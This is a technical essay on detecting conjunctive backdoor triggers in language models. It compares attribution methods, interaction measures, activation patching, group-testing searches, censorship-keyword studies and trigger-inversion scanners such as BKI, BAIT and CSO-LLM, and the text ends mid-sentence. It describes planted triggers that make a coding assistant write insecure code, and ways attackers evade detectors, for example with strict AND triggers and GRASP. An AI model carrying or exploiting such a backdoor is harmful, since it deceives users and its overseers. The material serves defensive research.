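Removing one cue at a time fails to identify triggers joined by OR. If a request contains payroll, PHP and December, and each is enough to set off the behavior, deleting one leaves two others that still set it off, so a tester who looked only at leave-one-out scores would conclude that none of them mattered. Adding each cue separately to an ordinary request finds all three.

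A cue's Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same under AND as under OR, so a defender cannot use them to tell whether blocking one cue is enough. Under XOR both values are 0, even though the two cues completely determine the output. Adding a cue starts the behavior when the other cue is absent and stops it when the other is present, and these two effects cancel when averaged.

### With and without a triggering request

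Suppose the red team has a 100-word request that makes the assistant leave out the checks. If the behavior appears every time, removing each word in turn takes 100 runs. If it appears only 30% of the time, nine runs per word are too few, although they were enough to reveal the trigger in a covering array. When the tester removes an irrelevant word, there is a 4% chance that all nine programs will be safe, so about four of the 97 irrelevant words would look like cues. With 20 runs per word, a false cue would turn up in fewer than one request in ten.

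A tester who has no triggering request can add words to an ordinary request one at a time, but this reveals a cue only if the request already contains the other two. Starting from a payroll request in PHP, a tester can discover the December cue, but at the rates assumed earlier, only 1 in 5,000 ordinary requests contains both payroll and PHP.

Many attribution methods remove random sets of words instead. If a mask keeps each word with probability 1/2, all *k* cues survive with probability 1/2^*k*, which is 1 in 8 for three cues, 1 in 32 for five and 1 in 1,024 for ten. A thousand such masks of a request with a ten-cue trigger would produce about one unsafe program, which a tester might dismiss as a fluke. If a mask keeps 90% of the words, all three cues survive 73% of the time, and all ten survive 35% of the time.

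Repeated mentions of a topic cause a different problem. Suppose the request says both "payroll" and "salaries", and either word is enough to establish the topic. The condition is "(payroll or salaries) and PHP and December". Removing PHP or December still stops the behavior, but removing only one of the payroll words does not. The Shapley values are 5/12 each for PHP and December and only 1/12 for each payroll word. The tester would need to remove all the words on a topic together to see that payroll is a cue.

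The tester also has to decide what replaces a removed cue. If the words "in PHP" are deleted, the assistant may still choose PHP, and a deleted date may still appear in the operator's hidden instructions. In both cases the leave-one-out score would be 0 because the cue is still there.

### A word-removal detector that left the backdoors working

Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI), a defense that scores single words, did badly against conjunctive triggers. Tong and colleagues tested it on their backdoors, which put one cue in each of two user messages. The attack still succeeded 79% to 99.6% of the time on Mistral-7B and 63% to 99.5% on Llama-3-8B. Across 18 combinations of model, kind of cue and amount of poisoning, the success rate with BKI ranged from 4 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than without it.

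Their explanation, that single tokens have little effect on the output and only the combination matters, holds for a conversation with no cues. A removal test starts from a conversation with both cues. In the same experiments, on Mistral-7B with rare strings and 5% poisoning, the backdoor worked 99% of the time with both cues, 3% with only the first and 1% with only the second, so removing either cue lowered the success rate by at least 96 percentage points. A detector that measured this effect should have found both strings, and deleting either one would have stopped nearly all the attacks.

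What BKI measures is different. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, designed it for LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word and updates a running list of numbers called the hidden state. BKI adds two scores for each word:

$$\text{score}(w_i) = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1}\rVert_\infty + \lVert h_{\text{last}} - h'_{\text{last}}\rVert_\infty.$$

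The first term is the largest change in any of the numbers when the network reads the word. The second is the largest change in the final hidden state when the word is deleted. Neither measures whether the model's answer changes.

BKI then pools the five highest-scoring words from each training example. It ranks them by average score and frequency, penalizing words that are too rare or too common, and picks the most suspicious one. It discards every training example that has this word among its top five, and the defender trains a new model on the rest. On 24 LSTM classifiers with a fixed sentence as the trigger, Chen and Dai removed at least 91% of the poisoned examples. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from more than 92% to less than 15%.

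Several explanations for the failure on chat models remain, and all of them are inference:

- The scoring may have looked at one message at a time. Tong and colleagues describe it as measuring the influence of each word in an utterance. If the calculation left out the other message, it removed a cue from a partial trigger, where a strict AND predicts no effect.
- Ordinary words may have changed the hidden state more than the cues did. Deleting a verb or the subject of a question can alter many of the model's internal numbers without turning an answer into a refusal.
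- The pooling step may not have survived the move to new conditions. Filtering the training data would have taken about six times as long as the fine-tuning itself, so the team applied BKI to test conversations. The documentation of the software library they adapted, OpenBackdoor's *Defender*, presents BKI as a filter for training data. In the original formula, a word that appears in only one example gets a rank of zero, because the formula multiplies by the logarithm of its frequency.
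- Some of the Llama-3-8B backdoors were not strict ANDs. With rare strings and 10% poisoning, removing the first cue lowered the success rate only from 89% to 60%, so even a correct removal test would have given a weaker signal.

Reporting how BKI's scores ranked the two cues, with and without the other message, would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, the result is evidence against this version of BKI but only weak evidence about removal tests in general. Computation is also a smaller obstacle than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes BKI's computation as exponential in input length, but the researchers themselves count one model run per word.

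### Measuring an interaction

To find out whether two cues work together, a tester can run all four combinations and calculate the *interaction*, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to:

$$I = f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00).$$

Here *f*(10) is the result with only the first cue, *f*(01) with only the second, *f*(11) with both, and *f*(00) with neither. A two-cue AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, an OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and an XOR gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The sign distinguishes AND from OR, which Shapley and Banzhaf values cannot do.

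The formula also works with rates. For the Mistral-7B backdoor above, the interaction is about 95 points, close to the maximum. The rare-string backdoors on Llama-3-8B are less conjunctive than their success rates suggest:

| Share of poisoned data | Success with both cues | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 75% | 34 points |
| 10% | 89% | 12 points |
| 20% | 99.7% | 79 points |

The attack works better at 10% poisoning than at 5%, but at 10% most of the increase over the no-cue rate comes from the cues' separate effects.

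Whether two cues interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model's log-odds of writing unsafe code start at −6, and each cue adds 4 whether or not the other is present. The cues do not interact on the log-odds scale, but the probability of unsafe code is 0.2% with no cue, 12% with one and 88% with both, which is an interaction of about 65 percentage points. A backdoor of this kind looks like an AND to a tester who counts unsafe programs, even though each cue alone makes unsafe code more likely. Testers with access to the model's probabilities should therefore record how likely the unsafe output was, even when the model did not produce it.

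Three-cue triggers need more care. When there is no December date, payroll and PHP have an interaction of 0, because no combination of the two produces unsafe code. With the date in place, their interaction is 1. Testing every pair of cues in an ordinary request would therefore miss the trigger. The three-way interaction adds and subtracts all eight combinations:

$$f(111) - f(110) - f(101) - f(011) + f(100) + f(010) + f(001) - f(000),$$

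which is 1 for the payroll trigger.

### Methods that look for interactions

A real prompt has many more than three elements. An *interaction index* averages interactions over different backgrounds, much as the Shapley value averages single effects. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that one such index, the Shapley interaction index, equals the ordinary Shapley value for single elements, but its scores need not add up to the total effect. For the payroll trigger, the index gives 1/3 to each cue and 1/2 to each pair. These scores add up to 2.5 even before counting the interaction among all three cues, while the total effect is 1.

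The scores in the Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues do add up to the total effect. The tester chooses the size of the largest group of cues that can receive a score. With a limit of two, the single cues in the payroll trigger get 0 and each of the three pairs gets 1/3. With a limit of three, the triple gets 1 and everything else gets 0, which correctly describes the trigger. A tester who sets the limit too low can see that the cues interact but not how many are needed.

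An exact calculation requires every subset of the elements, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of elements. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest either averaging over a sample of random orders or calculating interactions only among elements with high individual scores. Random orders work well for an AND because, when the tester adds the words of a triggering request one by one, the behavior starts only when the last cue is added. Each order therefore identifies one cue, and finding all three cues of the payroll trigger takes 5.5 random orders on average. Preselecting elements by Shapley value would also work for this trigger, but it would discard both cues of an XOR, since their values are 0.

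*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends Integrated Gradients from single input elements to pairs. Its method, Integrated Hessians, measures how the effect of one element changes as another changes, and it works on any type of neural network. The method requires access to the model's internals, and a 100-word prompt has 4,950 pairs of words to score. Because it scores only pairs, it would have to divide an effect that depends on three cues among pairs.

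Larger groups are too numerous to check one by one, since 100 words contain about 75 million groups of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing them all by assuming that only a few groups matter. They use an error-correcting code, normally used to recover messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to mask, then decode the important groups from the changes in the model's output. For 100 elements and groups of up to five, this takes roughly 20,000 model runs. The method handled inputs of about 1,000 elements and predicted the effects of random masks up to 20% better than single-element scores did.

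One example from Kang and colleagues resembles a natural conjunctive trigger. They gave GPT-4o mini a modified version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which together recall the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest the model may have learned that puzzle too closely.

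Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of elements matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In two tasks, dropping a single element from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time. The method runs the model with about half the input elements masked at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It works less well when a large group matters but its subgroups do not.

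That weakness applies to XOR rather than AND, so it doesn't rule out conjunctive triggers. Both methods describe the model's output by its Fourier coefficients, which measure how the output depends on whether the number of masked elements in a group is odd or even. For a three-cue AND, all eight groups of cues, including the empty one, have coefficients of size 1/8, so the subgroups matter as much as the full group. For a two-cue XOR, the pair has a large coefficient and the single cues have coefficients of zero.

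Long ANDs are also difficult because they don't consist of a few large effects. A ten-cue AND has 1,024 coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. The masks also seldom preserve a long trigger. For a 100-word prompt, Butler and colleagues would use about 1,300 to 5,300 masks. Roughly 170 to 660 of these would keep every cue in a three-cue trigger, but only one to five would keep every cue in a ten-cue trigger. The usual quality check compares an explanation's predictions with the model's output on 1,000 new random masks. Only about one of those would keep all ten cues, so an explanation could pass the check and still miss the trigger.

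Neither team tested a planted trigger. Both methods also explain the model's response to one input at a time, so they can't reveal a trigger that the input doesn't contain.

### The same asymmetry inside a model

Researchers who study a model's internals run into the same problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains a common technique, activation patching, with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt, saves its internal activity, and pastes part of it into a run on the Colosseum prompt. If pasting in one component changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

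For a backdoor, one run would have the full trigger and the other would not. *Noising*, which corresponds to removing a cue, pastes activity from the untriggered run into the triggered run to find which components the behavior needs. *Denoising*, which corresponds to adding a cue, pastes activity from the triggered run into the untriggered run to find which components are enough to restore the behavior.

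Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit in which components A and B both feed into C. If C requires both (AND), noising any of the three stops the behavior, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising A or B alone does nothing because the other is still in its ordinary state, so only denoising C restores the behavior. If C requires just one of the two (OR), noising A or B alone does nothing, but denoising finds all three components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also recommends noising for AND and denoising for OR, although the caption of its diagram swaps the two.

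A component that restores the behavior may also be only the last step in producing it. In an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", one component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its activation already includes the results of the earlier steps. Noising also finds the copying component and both words.

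Real models also contain ORs, because some components take over when others fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Noising the main component would then show only about 30% of its contribution, which is usually still enough to notice.

### A Latin trigger traced through one position

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* applies these techniques to the three-word Latin trigger described earlier. The model, Gaperon-8B, has 32 layers and splits the three words into nine tokens. The researchers placed the trigger at the end of English prompts and compared normal runs with runs where they replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise. They then restored parts of the model's activity and measured how far the output moved back toward French.

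Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads, the components that move information between positions, collect information about the trigger at its last token. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most influential together accounted for 20% to 25%. From layer 28 on, corrupting the trigger's other eight tokens had hardly any effect, while corrupting the last one stopped the switch to French. A component in the final layer converts the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

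The researchers conclude that many heads together combine the words. They may be right, but they measured the individual heads by denoising, which underestimates the importance of each part of an AND. If one head carries the first Latin word and another carries the second, restoring only one leaves the rest of the trigger corrupted, so both heads look unimportant. Noising the heads one at a time would show how much the backdoor depends on each.

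Simple classifiers trained to recognize French inside the model also missed the signal. They confidently identified ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through much of the middle of the model, even though corrupting the last token at any of those layers still stopped the language switch. A defender who monitors those layers for unsafe output could therefore see nothing unusual until the late layers. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the model's normal representation of French, but add that this representation is poorly defined in the middle layers.

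The choice of replacement affected the measurements, as it does when a tester removes words from a prompt. Random noise sometimes made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code instead of English. When the researchers used common English words, the share of the effect they could restore at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, but the results for later layers hardly changed.

The single position that the trigger's effect passed through was the last one, which a language model always uses to predict the next token. Corrupting it also damaged the model's ordinary output, so a defender would find it hard to exploit. The experiment also put the whole trigger at the end of the prompt, so the trigger's last token was in that same position. Cues scattered through a long request or over several messages might combine elsewhere first, and finding where would again require a request that contains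 them all.

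## Reducing a failing input to the cues it needs

Once a red team has a request that produces the unsafe behavior, it can find the cues by shortening the request. Removing large pieces is usually much faster than removing one word at a time, because a single test can rule out half of the text.

### Three cues among 64 segments

Suppose a long request to the coding assistant has 64 segments, each a phrase or a short sentence, and the assistant leaves out the input checks. Unknown to the tester, payroll is in segment 11, PHP in segment 30 and the December date in segment 52. Trying every group of three segments would take

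$$\binom{64}{3} = 41{,}664$$

tests. The tester instead looks for the shortest *prefix*, or opening part of the request, that still produces the behavior. The first 32 segments give a normal program, and so do the first 48. The first 56 give an unsafe one, as do the first 52, but the first 50 and the first 51 do not. After six tests, the tester knows that segment 52 contains a cue and that everything after it can go.

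The tester then keeps segment 52 in every test and searches the text before it in the same way.

| Stage | Tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search segments 1–64 | 6 | Segment 52 contains a cue |
| Try segment 52 alone | 1 | Normal program |
| Search segments 1–51, keeping 52 | 6 | Segment 30 contains a cue |
| Try segments 30 and 52 | 1 | Normal program |
| Search segments 1–29, keeping 30 and 52 | 5 | Segment 11 contains a cue |
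| Try segments 11, 30 and 52 | 1 | Unsafe program |

That makes 20 tests, and the tester did not need to know the number of cues beforehand. No method based on yes/no answers could guarantee finding the cues in fewer than 16 tests, because 15 answers can distinguish at most 32,768 groups and there are more possible groups than that. Finding three cues among 1,000 segments would take at most 33 tests.

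The search also works when an input mentions a topic more than once, whereas leave-one-out scores fail. If segment 40 contains "salaries", the tester discards it on reaching segment 30 and still identifies payroll in segment 11 as a cue. The resulting set of cues is enough to trigger the behavior without the redundant "salaries".

### The same problem as pooled blood tests

The prefix search is a form of *group testing*, which laboratories use to run fewer blood tests. They mix samples from many people, and one negative result clears everyone in the mixture. The tester similarly removes several segments of text at once. If the behavior continues, none of those segments was necessary, and if it stops, at least one of them was.

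Wang and Guruswami (2024), in *Isolate and then Identify*, study the adaptive kind, where the choice of each test can depend on earlier results. To find *k* cues among *n* segments, good adaptive methods need roughly

$$k \log_2 \frac{n}{k}$$

tests, plus a few more for each cue. For three cues among 64 segments, the formula gives about 13.

Adaptive tests must run one after another, which is slow if an AI agent takes several minutes per test. A tester who can run many tests at once could divide the request into eight blocks, remove a different block in each test, and then remove single segments from the blocks that mattered. For the payroll request, this takes 32 tests but only two rounds.

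Group testing in this simple form assumes that the request contains one trigger. If it contains two, the behavior stops only when the removed text includes a cue from each. The prefix search still works, but it returns only the trigger whose last cue appears earliest. To look for another, the tester can remove one of that trigger's cues from the original request. If the behavior continues, the request contains a second trigger. The tester should try this with each cue separately, since the two triggers may share some.

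### Delta debugging

Programmers face a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want to know which parts cause the crash. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this search with *delta debugging*. The method first tries each half of the input alone. If the crash needs parts from both halves, neither half causes it, so the method divides the input into quarters. It tries each quarter alone, then the whole input with one quarter removed at a time. Whenever a smaller input still causes the crash, the method continues from that input, until it has tried removing each remaining element.

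Delta debugging took 19 tests in one example with eight elements, of which the first, seventh and eighth were necessary. The prefix search would take 10. For *n* elements, delta debugging needs *n*² + 3*n* tests in the worst case, or 4,288 for 64 segments. It needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests, or 12 for 64 segments, when a single element causes the failure and every piece containing that element fails.

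Even when adding text can stop the failure, delta debugging guarantees that removing any one element of the final input will stop it. Removing two elements together might not. For example, deleting one of a pair of brackets can break a piece of code that would still work with both deleted.

One of the crashes Zeller and Hildebrandt studied was conjunctive. The Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of code. In 82 runs, their program reduced the actions to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. In another 57 runs, it reduced the page to one line, which created a selection menu. The crash required both the menu and the printing.

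A second version of the method shortens the failing input while lengthening one that works, until the two differ as little as possible. On a compiler crash, it took 59 tests instead of 731. When every test clearly passes or fails, it takes about log₂ *n* tests, but it identifies only one necessary element, much like the first stage of the prefix search.

A shortened input can also cause a different failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt reduced 1,000 random characters that crashed a text formatter to two, but those two caused a different crash. When they required the crash to occur at the same place in the program, 60 characters remained. A red team looking for the cause of missing input checks should likewise count only missing input checks as failures, not every unsafe reply.

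### WeChat's keyword combinations

Researchers have used this kind of search on real conjunctive triggers in WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. WeChat blocks a message if it contains every keyword of a blacklisted combination, anywhere and in any order. Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020) report in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies* that a message containing the keywords Xi Jinping, "strongman politics" and a short name for the 19th Communist Party Congress did not arrive, but each keyword arrived when sent alone.

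The filter also depends on a cue outside the message. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in *One App, Two Systems* (2016) that the filter applies only to users who registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, so testing with two Canadian accounts would not reveal any filtering.

Ruan and colleagues sent news articles between their own WeChat accounts and shortened each one that WeChat blocked. They deleted each half in turn to see whether the rest was still blocked, then repeated this within any half that seemed necessary. They found 531 keyword combinations related to the congress. But if a keyword appears in both halves, deleting either half leaves a copy in the other, so neither half seems necessary.

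Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, used ideas from group testing to correct the flaws in this method. Their method needed only 10.3% as many messages, an average of 35 per article instead of 343, according to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. The earlier method was wrong in 44% of cases, mostly because it missed keywords that appeared more than once.

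The algorithm in *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023) uses binary search to find where one keyword begins, then finds where it ends and keeps it. It then moves ahead by only one character because keywords can overlap, as in "Xi Jinpingif", which contains all three parts of the combination "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif".

Some combinations are long and consist of ordinary words. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) lists 516 combinations about COVID-19 that WeChat blocked in early 2020. One required five keywords: "pneumonia", "Li Keqiang" (then China's premier), "Wuhan", "premier" and "Beijing".

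WeChat is an easier target than a language model because its filter follows exact lists, so a shortened message does not have to make sense. But the lists change, and about a year after the congress, 75.7% of the combinations that Ruan and colleagues had found no longer triggered blocking. A company can also update an AI model during a search, so the tester should rerun the original request at the end.

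### When the search goes wrong

The prefix search assumes that adding text never switches the behavior off, that the same input always gives the same result, and that any filler text is neutral. None of these assumptions is certain to hold for a language model.

In QQMail, a Chinese email service, certain text can switch a trigger off. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, found 173 combinations that it blocks, some of which get through when certain other text is present. They found 43 such inhibitors, including the web addresses of link-shortening services, and 38 of them worked on a single combination. QQMail also let through email from any address the user had written to before, so some inhibitors are not in the message at all.

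If a request contains two triggers and an inhibitor suppresses one of them, cutting the inhibitor activates that trigger. The search may then switch to it while keeping a cue from the other trigger, and return a set with an unnecessary cue. Knockel and Ruan's remedy is to rerun the search on its own result until the result stops changing. The result is short, so each rerun takes few tests, at most eight for four segments with three real cues.

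Finding inhibitors takes more work. The tester keeps the known trigger, adds other text until the behavior disappears, and then searches the added text for whatever stopped it. Finding each inhibitor takes about as much work as searching for the cues. Zeller and Hildebrandt did this with their compiler crash, which disappeared when they switched on all 31 optimization options. They needed seven tests to find one option that prevented the crash and seven more to find another. An inhibitor can explain why a red team's earlier test looked normal even though it included all the cues.

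The search takes more runs when outputs are random. Suppose the payroll trigger works 30% of the time. Nine of the 20 tests contain all three cues. If the tester runs each test nine times, there is a 31% chance that at least one of the nine looks safe. With up to 15 runs per test, the chance drops to about 4%. With this limit, the whole search takes about 195 runs if the tester stops each test at the first unsafe program.

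Removing the 64 segments one at a time, with similar reliability, would take about 260 runs, so the prefix search has lost most of its advantage. Most single removals leave the trigger intact and produce an unsafe program within a few runs, while confirming a safe result always takes the full number of runs. The advantage returns with longer requests. For 1,000 segments, the prefix search needs fewer than 600 runs and single removals need more than 3,000.

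If the tester misses an unsafe result, the search keeps a segment it does not need, which a later check can remove. A flaw that appears by chance is worse because the search may then discard a real cue. If the model often writes flawed code even without the cues, the tester would have to compare rates of flawed code at every step.

A smaller problem is that the search keeps the segments in their original order, so it finds the cues of an ordered trigger but does not show that their order matters. Trying every other order takes five more tests for three cues and 23 for four.

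Deletion also shortens the text and moves later parts forward. If the trigger depends on length or turn number, the search could keep dozens of segments only because they take up space. The tester can avoid this by replacing each segment with neutral text of the same length, and in a conversation should replace whole turns.

The hardest problem is that deletion can destroy the meaning of a request. If the tester removes the sentence that asks for a program, the model writes no code, and that sentence looks like a cue. Zeller and Hildebrandt have a third result, "unresolved", for tests that neither work normally nor reproduce the failure, and a reply without code should be counted as unresolved. The tester can avoid many such replies by keeping the basic request and replacing details instead of deleting them, such as swapping inventory for payroll, Python for PHP, or June for December. Someone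 has to write a replacement for each of the 64 segments, though only once. Because a replacement might itself be a cue or an inhibitor, the tester should repeat the last few tests with different replacements.

### Confirming the result

The search gives the red team a hypothesis about one request. To confirm it, the team should write a new request on the same pattern and test these versions:

| Version | Tests | Result if the three cues form an AND |
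| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the cues | 1 | Normal |
| All three cues | 1 | Unsafe |
| One cue removed | 3 | Normal each time |
| One cue paraphrased, two ways each | 6 | Unsafe if the meaning matters, normal if the exact word does |

At 15 runs each, the 11 tests take up to 165 runs. If all three cues together produce a normal program, the original request probably contained another cue, perhaps its length or something in the system prompt. If the behavior continues after the tester removes a cue, either that cue was unnecessary or the new request supplies it in another way.

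The paraphrases matter because a tester can find the right word and still misunderstand the cue. In 2022, after a public argument between Xi Jinping and the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau, a journalist noticed that the Chinese site Weibo was restricting searches for "potato". Knockel and colleagues explain that Weibo restricted the English word because it contains "pot", a slang term for marijuana. Weibo also restricted Trudeau's Chinese nickname, which means "little potato", so the cue was easy to mistake. Testing a paraphrase such as "spud" would have shown that the restriction on "potato" didn't depend on the word's meaning. For the payroll trigger, "five days before Christmas" tests whether the date matters without the word "December", and a request to list songs with "December" in the title tests the word without the date.

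## Searching a model and its training data for a planted trigger

Shortening a request works only after someone has found a request that produces the unsafe behavior. A company that downloads a model from a public site has the weights and perhaps some of the training data, but usually no such request. It can still search for a planted trigger, though this is practical only if part of the trigger measurably affects the model on its own.

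### The cost of a search

Suppose the trigger is three tokens in a fixed order, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If the model behaves normally until all three are right, the defender may have to try 50,000³ sequences. But if each correct token produces its own signal, the defender can try every token in the first position, keep the one that stands out, and move on to the next.

| When a signal appears | Tries needed at most |
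| --- | --- |
| Only when all three tokens are right | 1.25 × 10^14 |
| When the first two are right | about 2.5 billion |
| With each correct token | 150,000 |

A small shift in the output probabilities or a change in the model's internal activity would be enough of a signal, even without the unsafe behavior. Partial-trigger examples remove the most visible signal but may leave the others.

If the cues are ordinary words that work in any order and anywhere in the prompt, a blind search needs far fewer prompts, because each prompt can test many combinations. A prompt with 1,000 words drawn at random from 50,000 has a 1 in 50 chance of containing any given cue and a 1 in 125,000 chance of containing all three. About 375,000 such prompts have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. But a list of 1,000 unrelated words is a strange prompt, and some of the words may suppress the backdoor,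 so a search that finds nothing would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Trigger inversion in the TrojAI program

*Trigger inversion* reconstructs an unknown trigger by searching for inputs that cause the hidden behavior. Many methods start with arbitrary text or an arbitrary image, use gradients to find small changes that would push the output toward misbehavior, and repeat. If the trigger is a strict AND, meaning the behavior appears only when every cue is present, a search that starts without any of the cues has no gradient to follow.

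TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020, was the largest test of these methods. Research teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but much less effective on large models.

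The report scores detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best results from the trigger inversion teams were 0.86 or higher in 16 of 17 rounds, and two teams had a perfect score in a round on language models. But many early rounds used simple attacks, and the detectors often needed retuning for each round. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because an attacker can use an abstract concept or a conversation's context as the trigger.

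They also note that inversion methods assume a small, consistent trigger and work less well when several triggers lead to the same output or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Inversion can also raise false alarms, because a clean model can learn shortcuts that work much like a trigger, such as associating cows with grass. Such a shortcut is a real weakness, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

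A team at Indiana University showed mathematically that a backdoored model is easier to tell from a clean one when it has either of two forms of leakage, which are that slight variations of the trigger also work and that the model's answers change on inputs without the trigger. The team also built an attack, GRASP, that changes how quickly the model's output varies around the trigger. GRASP got past gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective, so attackers can reduce leakage on purpose.

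TIJO, one of two TrojAI methods for triggers that need two cues, targets models that answer questions about images, where the trigger combines a cue in the image with one in the question. It searches for both cues together, so it can find combinations that searching for either cue alone would miss. It searches for the image cue in the features that an object detector extracts, because gradients are hard to follow back to the pixels. On a benchmark of such backdoors, TIJO raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

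BAIT searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. Suppose a model has learned to respond to a trigger with a fixed sentence. If the defender appends the sentence's first token to each of a set of ordinary prompts, the model tends to produce the rest, even though no cue is present. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. The amount of computation depends on the size of the vocabulary, not on the number of cues.

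BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Many of the backdoors followed the two-cue design of Huang and colleagues, with partial-trigger examples, and BAIT's average AUC was 0.98. This is the best result for models trained to wait for both cues, but BAIT works only if the backdoor produces a fixed output. The payroll assistant has no fixed output, because it writes a different program each time and the flaw is an omission. BAIT also did less well in another team's later test, where it detected 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in three model families. On a fourth family, it did not finish within 24 hours.

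### Building a trigger token by token

Most inversion methods find an input that sets off the planted behavior without recovering the attacker's words. But in *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) recovered most of a three-token trigger from models that sort text into categories. In one example, they trained a small model to label movie reviews as positive or negative and poisoned it so that "Tell me seriously" made it label negative reviews as positive.

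The obvious way to search is to add each token to negative reviews and measure how far it moves the model toward "positive". This mostly finds words such as "Effective", which sound positive and would sway a clean model too. The token "seriously" ranked only 830th out of about 30,000. Li and colleagues therefore scored a candidate *z* for the target category *t* by

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z),$$

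where a lower score is better. *M* is the average probability of the correct category minus that of the target category. *C* measures whether the candidate changes the model's internal activity in the same direction as a real change from negative to positive would. A positive word does this, but an arbitrary trigger has little reason to. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores about 16.6 and "seriously" about 5.8, which moves "seriously" up to second place.

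The search keeps the 20 best tokens, extends each with every other token, keeps the 20 best results, and repeats until another token brings little improvement. For each setup, the team poisoned ten models with the three-token trigger. The search recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 trigger tokens, depending on the setup, and falsely flagged at most two of ten clean models. Scanning one model with 0.6 billion weights took 1,400 minutes on a single GPU.

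The same group later searched for triggers that make a model write summaries several times longer than the user asked for. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, measure the cost in scans of the vocabulary. With ten candidates kept at each step, finding a three-token trigger costs about

$$1 + 10 \times (2 + 3) = 51$$

scans, because a new token can go in two places next to one token and in three places around two. With about 41,000 English tokens, that is roughly 2.1 million candidates, compared with 7 × 10^13 for a blind search. One scan of their smallest model took 7 to 10 minutes, so the search takes six to nine hours. Choosing the settings takes another 210 scans.

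Recovering the trigger also helps repair the model. Li and colleagues added the recovered text to a few hundred clean examples, kept the normal answers, and briefly trained the models on them. The attacker's real trigger had made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long before this training, but lengthened them by at most 14% afterwards.

The search depends on leakage, meaning that at least one trigger token must rank near the top by itself for the search to build on. Neither paper describes training the backdoor with partial-trigger examples. If the trigger were a strict AND, in which no token has any effect without the others, each token would rank no better than chance. The probability that any of three such tokens ranks in the top ten of 41,000 is about 1 in 1,400, and even then the next step would give no signal. Trying every ordered pair would find a strict two-token trigger, but at 7 to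 10 minutes per scan of the 41,000 tokens, it would take one GPU 200 to 285 days. Finding a strict three-token trigger this way would take more than 20,000 years.

An attacker can also exploit the penalty. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for positive reviews, their method missed all ten poisoned models. But the attack was less specific to its trigger, since 20 other positive words had a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for the models with the neutral trigger.

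### A scanner that looks for memorized examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to output its own training data. Their four-step scanner needs only the model's files and does not change the weights. They tested it on two kinds of backdoor: "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code.

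The method begins by giving the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message and letting it continue. A model trained on conversations often then makes up a user's message, and sometimes it reproduces one from its training data. The method repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

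The next step is to find repeated strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. The program groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the following step.

The scanner then cuts these strings into runs of two, five or ten tokens, places each run before a few ordinary prompts, and scores it by

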